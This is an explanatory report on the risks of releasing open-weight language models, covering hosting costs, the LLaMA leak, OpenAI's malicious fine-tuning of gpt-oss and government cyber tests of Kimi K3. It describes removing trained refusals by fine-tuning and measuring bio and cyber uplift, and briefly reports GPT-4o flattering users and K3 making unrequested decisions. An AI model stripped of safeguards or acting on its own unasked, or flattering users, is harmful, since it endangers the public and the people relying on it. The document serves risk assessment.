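# Releasing and self-hosting open-weight language models: proliferation risks and release decisions

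## What releasing a model's weights means and what it takes to run them

A large language model is a computer system that continues text, for example by answering a question or finishing a half-written program. Most people use one over the internet, through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, while the company that built the model keeps it on its own machines. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the trained model as a set of files that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen series and OpenAI's gpt-oss were all released this way. So was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026 and which was then the largest open-weight model.

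Once people have copies of a model's weights on their own machines, the developer cannot see what they do with the model, correct faults in their copies or take those copies back. How much this loss of control matters depends on what the model can do and what the same people could have done without it.

### Weights, and how much of a model a developer publishes

The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. A modern model has billions of them. To produce text, the software breaks the user's input into tokens (roughly word fragments), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these through many layers of multiplication by the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights stay fixed throughout. They hold the information the model learned and determine how it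 tends to behave, including its tendency to refuse certain requests, so a copy of the weights is for practical purposes a copy of the model.

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with over 100 expert contributors. Once the weights are released, anyone can download the trained model, paying only for bandwidth.

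Bengio and colleagues describe a range of release options, starting with models no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Next come models that people can use only through an app, and then models with an API, an interface that lets other people's programs send requests to the model. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour or knowledge. In all these cases the developer keeps the weights, and the model counts as closed. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are open-weight because people can download their weights. A few developers also publish the training data and training code.

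Only that last group can fairly be called "open source", although the press and many companies use the term for any model with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the code behind the model and enough detail about the training data for others to build something similar. NVIDIA lists Kimi K3's training data and the way Moonshot collected it as undisclosed, so the model falls well short of the definition. Moonshot also released the weights under its own licence, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power.

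Missing training data seriously hampers researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does, but it does little to prevent misuse, because the weights are enough to run and modify the model. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it does little to stop people who are willing to break it.

### From a file to a working service

Someone who has a model's weights also needs hardware to run it. For all but small models, that means graphics cards (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of multiplications at once and have their own fast memory. The weights must fit in that memory for the model to answer at a reasonable speed. Small models can also run on an ordinary processor, but more slowly.

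Running a model also requires serving software, such as the free programs vLLM and SGLang. These programs load the weights onto the cards, split them across several cards if one is too small, queue requests from different users and send back the generated text. They also open a network address that people can reach through a chat page and other programs can reach directly. vLLM's set-up page for *Kimi K3* uses the same request format as OpenAI's commercial service, so a program written for a closed model needs little more than a new address to work with a privately hosted one. Whoever runs the server decides whether to open the address to the whole internet or keep it private.

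That server may be on the user's premises or in a distant data centre. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local hosting, on hardware the user controls, from managed hosting, where another organisation runs the machines and users send requests. Renting a machine and running the model on it oneself falls between the two. Self-hosting covers both owned and rented servers. Managed hosting is a form of hosted access, which is how people use closed models, and it is also available for many open-weight models.

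Open-weight models can still have some oversight when people use them through a managed service. The provider can watch for abuse and, as Solaiman and colleagues note, block a user at any time. But the people a provider would most like to block can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

### How much memory, and what it costs

The first thing to work out is whether the weights fit. Computers store each parameter with a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte:

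memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers have usually trained models at 16 or 32 bits per parameter. Rounding the parameters to fewer bits, called quantisation, shrinks the file but reduces quality somewhat. Running the model takes more memory than the weights alone, because the software must also store data about the text it is processing. Solaiman and colleagues put the extra at around 20%, though long texts can require more.

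For a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the formula gives 8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes, or 16 gigabytes (GB), and about 19 GB with the allowance for running it. That fits on one 24 GB gaming graphics card. At 4 bits, the weights shrink to 4 GB, which fits in the memory of many laptops.

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at 16 bits, which is more than most single cards hold. Quantising it to 4 bits reduces this to 70 billion × 4 ÷ 8, or 35 GB. Adding a fifth brings the total to 42 GB, so quantisation makes the model small enough for a hobbyist to run on one 48 GB workstation card.

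Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters at about 4 bits each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes (TB). Hyperstack measured the actual files at 1.56 TB. They are larger because the format stores a scaling factor with each block of weights, and the files also include the part of the model that handles images. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or about 104 billion parameters. This greatly reduces computation but doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be loaded.

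According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Kimi K3 barely fits on a single machine with eight NVIDIA B300 cards and needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200s. Eight B200s hold at most 1.5 TB, slightly less than the size of the model's files.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Smallest convenient hardware | Rent per hour, late 2026 | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 16 bits | 16 GB | one 24 GB card | about $0.16 to $0.27 | anyone with a good gaming PC |
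| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | 35 GB | one 48 GB card | about $0.33 to $0.53 | a hobbyist or small firm |
| Kimi K3, about 4 bits | 1.4 TB (1.56 TB measured) | eight B300 cards | about $54 to $87 | a company or laboratory, or a person with some money for a few hours |

The prices for the small cards are among the cheaper offers in Unit Price Index's *Cloud GPU Rental* listings (2026) on 3 December. The site earns commission on rentals, so these prices are best read as a guide to the bottom of the market. For the B300, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 an hour at the end of November, or about $87 for eight. The rental company Runpod advertises $10.49 a card. The low figure comes from Spheron (2026), another rental company, which in mid-November offered eight B300s for $53.92 an hour on "spot" terms, meaning that the cards are surplus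 capacity the owner can reclaim when someone else wants it.

All of these numbers are uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge* (2026) reports that in mid-October the older H100 card rented for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

K3 can also run on older cards. Hyperstack got it working on 32 H100s, a generation that vLLM's developers did not list among their minimum requirements, for $64 an hour at spot prices. Downloading the files took about half an hour, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after launch. Hyperstack has an interest in making this look easy. It says in its guide that the full million-token context (the length of text the model can take in at once) is still available on the older hardware, but its log shows room for about 140,000 tokens across all users, which suggests that this cheap setup gives up a good part of it.

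Running K3 on B300s therefore costs around $700 for an eight-hour day, or about $62,000 for a month of continuous use. Buying the hardware costs much more. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of a single H200 card at roughly $32,000 in early 2025, or $256,000 for the eight that a large DeepSeek model then needed, excluding the server. They argue that publishing a model is different from making it accessible, and that high running costs can deter malicious users as well as everyone else.

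A bill of $87 an hour will stop a casual misuser, but it would hardly trouble an organised fraud ring or a state. Cost alone also will not confine an ability to large machines for long. DeepSeek used its large R1 model to train much smaller ones to imitate it (a technique called distillation), and the version with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer, though it is weaker than the original.

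### What a developer gives up on release

When a developer runs a model as a service, every request passes through its machines, so it can look for patterns of abuse in the traffic. It can filter inputs and outputs, usually with smaller models. It can also ask customers who they are and close the accounts of those who break the rules. If somebody discovers a fault, the developer can patch the model for all users at once or withdraw it.

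Self-hosting removes all these controls. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone who holds the weights can switch off any filters the developer publishes with them. The developer can't monitor use or check customers, because the traffic never reaches it. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

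A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders soon found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, OpenAI could not have rolled back the copies they already had.

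Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one safeguard that remains after release, because the refusals are part of the weights. But fine-tuning can remove them, and it takes far less computing power than the original training. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them burdensome.

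The developer also no longer learns how people use the model, so it has trouble finding out later whether releasing it was a mistake.

Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the safeguards on closed models at a high rate, but a provider that notices a successful attack can change its filters the same day and ban the account. For open-weight models, sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, can delete a model. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real obstacle for casual users, but it does not stop anyone who already has a copy or knows where to look for one.

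In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but copies kept circulating. Within days of the leak the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop by storing each weight in 4 bits. At that precision, the model's 7 billion weights take up 3.5 GB.

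The LLaMA leak seems to have done little harm, mostly because the model was weak by present standards. A dangerous model would have spread the same way. The leak also shows that giving weights to a few hundred outsiders is not very different from giving them to everyone. Nobody had to break into Meta's systems to get the weights, since one careless or malicious recipient was apparently enough to leak them.

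### Proliferation, uplift and marginal risk

Writers on AI policy have borrowed the word "proliferation" from arms control. It means the irreversible spread of a capability to actors who lacked it. Weapons material is hard to make and move, whereas model weights can be copied perfectly at almost no cost.

Three kinds of misuse dominate the discussion. A model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them could help criminals and states carry out cyberattacks. A model with enough knowledge of biology or chemistry might help someone make a weapon they could not have made alone, and several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule this out through testing. Fraud and propaganda require less capable models, since any fluent model can write thousands of convincing scam messages or political posts.

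Supporters of open weights point to several benefits. A hospital or law firm can keep confidential data on its own machines. Users can adapt a model to a minority language or a narrow task for far less than it costs to train one from scratch. Outside researchers can examine the model's internals for flaws that its developer missed. Buyers have an alternative to a handful of large companies, which should hold down prices and spread power more widely.

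Weighing a release requires knowing the model's uplift, which is how much it improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools available to them. In principle, an experiment can measure uplift by giving one group the model and another group only a search engine, setting both the same task (or a harmless stand-in), and comparing how many people succeed. The result depends heavily on who takes part, since a model may help a novice a lot and an expert not at all.

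Marginal risk applies the same reasoning to a release. It is the risk that publishing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an equally capable open-weight model is already out, releasing another may add very little. The existence of an equally capable closed model does less to lower the marginal risk, because its provider can still filter requests and ban users. Marginal risk therefore depends heavily on the capability lag, the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed one. Bengio and colleagues estimate that, as of early 2026, open-weight models were less than a year behind frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time.

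They also raise the objection that small increments add up. In an invented example, ten successive releases each increase the total risk by 5%, and every developer compares its own model only with the one before. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, yet by the tenth release the total risk has risen by 63%. Any rule that measures a release against the latest public model has this weakness.

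Because publishing weights is irreversible, both Bengio and colleagues and Casper and colleagues see value in staged release. The developer widens access in steps, for instance from outside testers to paying customers of a hosted service and then to the public, and gathers evidence at each step. The developer can still change the plan at any point before publishing the weights.

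## OpenAI's open language models: GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and those of its next open-weight language model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Both times it tried to find out what outsiders might do with the model before releasing it in full, which could not be undone. It released smaller versions of GPT-2 first and watched how people used them. For gpt-oss, it trained a private copy to be as dangerous as its engineers could make it, measured the result, and then released the ordinary version all at once.

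### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 was an early large language model that OpenAI trained on 40 GB of internet text to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fluent prose, which was new at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), the company said it would therefore withhold the trained model and release a much smaller one.

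The small version had 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI moved only in May to what it called a "staged release" of the larger versions. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that it expected to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this plan. By then it had given several research institutions early access to the full model. Researchers at Cornell University showed people articles that GPT-2 had written, and 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to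 write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. It also looked for signs that people were already using the smaller versions to do harm, and found no strong evidence that they were.

The last finding is limited because OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies and had to rely on misuse that somebody noticed and recognised as GPT-2's work. The Cornell results were more useful for the release decision. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and that of the 774-million-parameter version at 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little to what anyone could already download.

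In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-size GPT-2, which took about $50,000 worth of computing to train. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that larger language models than GPT-2 had come out since the summer, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

Some researchers dismissed OpenAI's handling of the GPT-2 release as a publicity stunt. It did attract publicity, as newspapers that would normally have ignored a language model ran stories about one too dangerous to release. Critics also complained that withholding the weights kept other scientists from checking OpenAI's results. But OpenAI continued with partnerships and follow-up reports for nine months, which seems like a lot of work for a stunt when the February announcement alone could have produced the headlines. GPT-2 turned out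 to be far too weak to justify much alarm. Whether the caution was reasonable depends on what OpenAI could have known in February, when nobody had tested a similar model on the public.

Staged release also works only if the weights stay secret between steps. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days. Most research on a model's effects takes longer than that, at least weeks and often months.

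### Training gpt-oss to do harm

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all at the company, modified the model as a determined attacker would, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. Developers at the time usually estimated the danger of an open-weight model by sending it harmful requests and counting how often it refused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that this is the wrong test because it measures the model as released, and a determined attacker will change the model first.

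gpt-oss comes in two sizes, and they worked on the larger, gpt-oss-120b. Their imagined attacker is skilled in machine learning, has good training software, can gather specialised data, and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. The attacker cannot build a model of this quality from nothing. Someone who could would have no need of OpenAI's weights.

Such a person could do two things to the model: remove its refusals, and make it better at dangerous work. The team tried both and found the refusals easy to remove. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its scores on tests of general ability. This agrees with what Casper and colleagues say about trained safeguards. The release decision therefore could not rely on the refusals and depended on how much the model could do for someone without them.

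Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help towards making a known biological threat than they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so the team used o3 as the main comparison. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get from the closed model by tricking it. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

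### Biology: mostly below o3, slightly ahead of other open weights

For biology, the team trained the model on specialist material and gave it a web browser, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing raises scores on this kind of test. They then ran four tests, most of which use harmless laboratory problems as stand-ins for the steps where a would-be attacker is likely to get stuck.

| Test | What the model has to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
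|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | one point better | about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | find the mistake in a laboratory procedure | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | write long answers to questions about biological threats | worse | level with all three, within the margin of error |
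| TroubleshootingBench | explain what went wrong in procedures that are not online | worse | clearly better than all of them |

The fine-tuned model scored higher than human experts on Gryphon Free Response, where the experts scored only about 20%. The released model scores zero on that test because it refuses to answer. The fine-tuned model stayed below the experts' 54% on ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in procedures, even though the team had prepared extra training data for this weakness.

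TroubleshootingBench is the most informative of the four. Specialists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had carried out themselves and could not find online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. It is also the test where gpt-oss clearly led the other open-weight models, even before the malicious fine-tuning.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran more tests with the team. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

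The team did not give any of the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, and they say this understates what those models could do in an attacker's hands. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, since an attacker willing to spend a million dollars on gpt-oss could have spent it on DeepSeek R1 instead.

### Cybersecurity: hardly any gain

For cybersecurity, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string of text. They trained the model on 264 of these, from high-school to university level, and kept professional-level ones for the final test. They also used five "cyber ranges", small simulated networks in which an attacker must chain several steps. Four of the five were rated easy.

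After the training, scores on the professional challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On the ranges, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues expected a human professional to solve all five ranges.

OpenAI's explanation is that removing refusals and adding browsing, which had both helped in biology, were no use in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the security tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The model did not try browsing in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools, or dropped a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily on general skills of this sort, so a little more training on security puzzles could not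 be expected to fix these failures. Several other methods of drawing out more ability added at most four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would go by fitting a curve to the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts:

share solved (%) = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α))

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α describes how much the attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is smaller, the model tends to repeat its mistakes and each retry adds less. On their data, solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. They think that would deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live network. Someone searching published code for flaws on their own machine would not be deterred, because failed attempts use only computing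 time. At 4 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 GB for its weights and fits on one 80 GB card, so several hundred attempts are practical for this second kind of attacker.

### How the scores led to release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) frames the release decision as two questions: whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the tests and concluded that an adversary could not reach High, even with OpenAI's own training tools. On the second question, OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

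Three outside reviewers, SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, also checked the method and commented on the study before publication. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Some of those 11 altered the experiment itself, for example by adding a test of procedures that models could not have seen. But the reviewers had no vote on whether to release the model, and OpenAI chose both the threshold and the tests used to decide whether gpt-oss had crossed it.

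Wallace and colleagues caution that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability to what is openly available, and that their measurements are noisy. They say the results "contributed to" the release decision but did not settle it.

### Is this really the worst case?

The team measured what a capable group at OpenAI could get from the model in the time it had, with a budget in the low millions. That is a lower limit on what is possible, so "worst-case" is too strong a description. The result doesn't show how much more a better-funded attacker could get.

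There are some reasons to think gpt-oss's capabilities could not be raised much further. The model had already been trained extensively, so little easy improvement was left. Its biology scores did not rise when it answered each question many times and the most common answer was used, and the extra methods in cybersecurity barely helped.

However, Wallace and colleagues list several limits to their work. Their training data were fairly small and, for cybersecurity, contained no examples of real, previously unknown flaws. They ran the model with simple software, although other researchers have had better results with set-ups in which several copies of a model divide up a task. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biological material out of the original training data, and the team did not try putting it back, which an attacker with money and expert advice might well do.

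The estimate is probably high for a criminal gang, or an extremist group with one good programmer, because few such groups could match OpenAI's staff and software. It is less informative about a government weapons programme, which has scientists who could supply what the training data lacked and can afford to spend much more than a few million dollars. But such a programme also has less need of gpt-oss, because it has other models and its own experts, so this gap in the study is less worrying.

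Casper and colleagues argue more broadly that nobody yet knows which set of attacks a developer would have to run before it could call the result a worst case. Researchers have found several ways besides fine-tuning to alter a model and weaken its safeguards. Results also vary a lot with the details of the attack. A defence that holds against one version may fail against another, and there are too many versions to test them all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement of research needs, also treats the choice of attacks as an open problem.

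A negative result is also weaker evidence than a positive one. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canadian legislators that tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If OpenAI's copy had designed a working attack, that would have shown the model was dangerous, but its failure to do so doesn't show that someone else would also have failed.

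### What a small increase in biological ability amounts to

OpenAI released a model that, by its own account, might make biological misuse slightly easier. That is defensible if the increase is small enough and the benefits large enough, but the study gives no way to compare them because it reports the increase only as a few points on a test. Nobody knows how many points correspond to one more person being able to make a pathogen, and the relation is probably not linear. A gain of a few points may make no difference if the model still lacks some essential skill, but it may matter a great deal if it reflects the last skill the model was missing.

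Much therefore depends on the claim that o3 was safely below High, and later evidence casts some doubt on it. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices answered biosecurity questions. Those who could use several leading models, including o3, gave answers about four times as accurate as those who had only internet search. This suggests that scoring below o3 on most tests should have been less reassuring than it seemed in August 2025. The trial does not prove that o3 had reached High in 2025, because participants could also use other models, and answering questions is very different from growing anything in a laboratory.

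Open-weight models were also getting close to the High threshold. In July 2025, a month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that it treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. They also warned that a series of small steps can add up to High capability.

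### A decision that has to hold against later attacks

The tests measured what attackers could do with gpt-oss in August 2025. The weights have not changed since, but people now have better software for running models as agents, and stronger models that can write training data for weaker ones. Casper and colleagues point out that a little fine-tuning and more time to reason have already raised some models well above their advertised ability, and that developers poorly understand this kind of hidden potential. If someone discovers such potential in gpt-oss, OpenAI can no longer act on it because the weights are already public.

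However, an attacker with better techniques will normally apply them to the best model available. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattacks. The strongest open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from that February. A hacker who can run GLM-5.2 has little reason to use gpt-oss. The harm attributable to the gpt-oss release is therefore concentrated in the months before a better open-weight model came out, though a model that fits on a single graphics card may stay useful for longer to people with little hardware.

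That argument holds for OpenAI only because others kept releasing stronger models. It doesn't hold for whoever releases the most capable open-weight model, since no better model is public. Because later attacks are possible, that developer has reason to leave a margin below the danger threshold at release.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting warning levels lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose filters and account checks reduce the risk. The recommendation carries some weight because the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a company that itself publishes open-weight models. By this standard, OpenAI's test was too lenient, because it held gpt-oss to the same High threshold that OpenAI uses for models it can monitor and withdraw.

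### Deciding who the attacker is

Any judgement of the gpt-oss study depends on the attacker the team had in mind. Zhang argues that developers should describe the attacker in writing before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance. Otherwise, two companies can report the same result and mean different things by it.

Zhang proposes six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money, and time. Each has several levels, which Zhang draws from research on terrorism and cybercrime. RAND, an American research institute, had used a similar approach to rank the people who might steal a model's weights. One of its categories is a competent professional working alone, with a few weeks and up to $10,000 to spend.

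In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues specify the attacker's skill, training software and budget, but not how long the attacker has or how many people are involved. Time matters a great deal for a result such as the 367 attempts, which would be prohibitive for someone with one evening on a live network but trivial for someone with a month and a private server. Zhang makes the same point about evaluations in general, asking whether five attempts or a hundred better reflect what a given attacker could sustain.

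The study also involves two different people. An expert with a large budget fine-tunes the model, while OpenAI's definition of High concerns a novice who wants to make a biological threat. The two need not know each other because, as Tse and colleagues note, once one person has produced a harmful version of a model, anyone can pass it on. The novice can then download the result of a million-dollar effort. OpenAI was therefore right to give its simulated attacker more resources than any novice has. A full profile would describe both people and the link between them, including whether the expert would have any motive to share the model.

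Few developers describe their attackers this carefully. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that the descriptions ranged from detailed to absent. Magic, an American start-up, describes its attacker as a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Most of the detailed descriptions come from companies that keep their weights private. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little on the subject, although they have the least chance of correcting a mistake after release.

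### How many developers run such tests

OpenAI hoped that other developers would also run malicious fine-tuning tests before releasing their models. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported doing so, though a later one, Inkling, has since undergone similar tests. They also warn that if evaluators test only the released version of a model, developers have an incentive to add shallow safeguards that do well on the test but that anyone can remove afterwards.

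In RAND's *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) observe that most evaluation methods were designed for closed models and miss the risks particular to open weights. They propose four practices to fill the gap, which they call proportional evaluation. In the fullest count so far, they compare these practices with how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

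Casper is also an author of the RAND review, so it isn't fully independent of the earlier survey. Some companies may also run tests that they never publish, but these are of little use to anyone else deciding whether to host a model or build on it. Cost does not seem a good reason for the larger companies to skip testing. Casper and colleagues estimate that some fine-tuning attacks take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a developer could run at least those before release, even if it could not afford an experiment on OpenAI's scale.

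## Kimi K3: open weights close to the frontier

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, two government institutes tested how well the model could attack computer systems. K3 did much worse than the best closed models but better than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at this kind of work. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within months, so it matters a lot how much defenders can do in that time.

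### Eleven days from launch to download

Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), describes K3 as weaker overall than two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but stronger than the other models Moonshot tested. The post doesn't discuss misuse, but it warns users about three weaknesses: K3's output can become unstable if the software around it doesn't pass its earlier reasoning back to it, it sometimes makes decisions nobody asked it to make, and it is noticeably worse to use than the two closed models.

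Moonshot released the hosted version of Kimi K3 before the weights, which made this a staged release of a sort. But it promised on launch day to publish the weights by 27 July, so outside tests had little chance of changing the plan.

Moonshot gave no reason in the post for publishing the weights, and it did not respond to Krywko's request for comment for *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, gave Krywko a commercial explanation. US export controls limit the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy, and publishing the weights lets other companies run K3 on machines they already own. Moonshot can still sell access through its own service. This fits what happened at launch, when demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped taking new subscriptions within days.

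Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a licence clause aimed at companies that sell access to models over the internet. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 only required large businesses to display the model's name. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

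The clause protects Moonshot's income and has little to do with safety. It restricts large hosting companies, which can monitor their users, but not people who run K3 privately. It also did not slow distribution much. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own prices. Moonshot also released some of its own software for running the model and for operating AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

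### What the two governments found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their joint results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two skills: turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and breaking through a whole network.

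For the first, they used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner does not want. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs inside web pages, and records how far it gets with each. At the early stages, the model only has to reach the flawed code and make it crash. Later it must read and change the program's memory. At the last stage, called arbitrary code execution, it must make the program run whatever code it chooses.

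In a test of cyberattack ability, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 tasks, but the leading models did so on an average of 20. K3's whole score therefore came from the earlier stages, which are much less useful to an attacker, so the gap is probably wider in practice than the scores suggest. These results don't rule out that K3 could occasionally achieve code execution. If the tasks were independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each would fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

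The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to one part of the network and must complete the 32 steps of an attack in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached 11, and the leading US models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best closed models.

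UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it and gives it a foothold. K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts on a simulated network, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a 10% rate would be useful to a criminal who doesn't care which company he breaks into, because seven independent attempts would give him about an even chance of at least one success. Real attacks would often be less successful, since the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers deliberately planted.

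K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. If K3 had refused, anyone with the weights could have trained the refusals away, as with gpt-oss, but an attacker using K3 can skip that step.

The evaluators had switched off the safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, points out that K3 was therefore not compared with the versions ordinary customers get. This matters a good deal for marginal risk, because when Fable 5's filters flag a cybersecurity request, Anthropic passes it to a weaker model. A criminal choosing between a Fable 5 account and a copy of K3 might reasonably have preferred K3, despite its lower scores.

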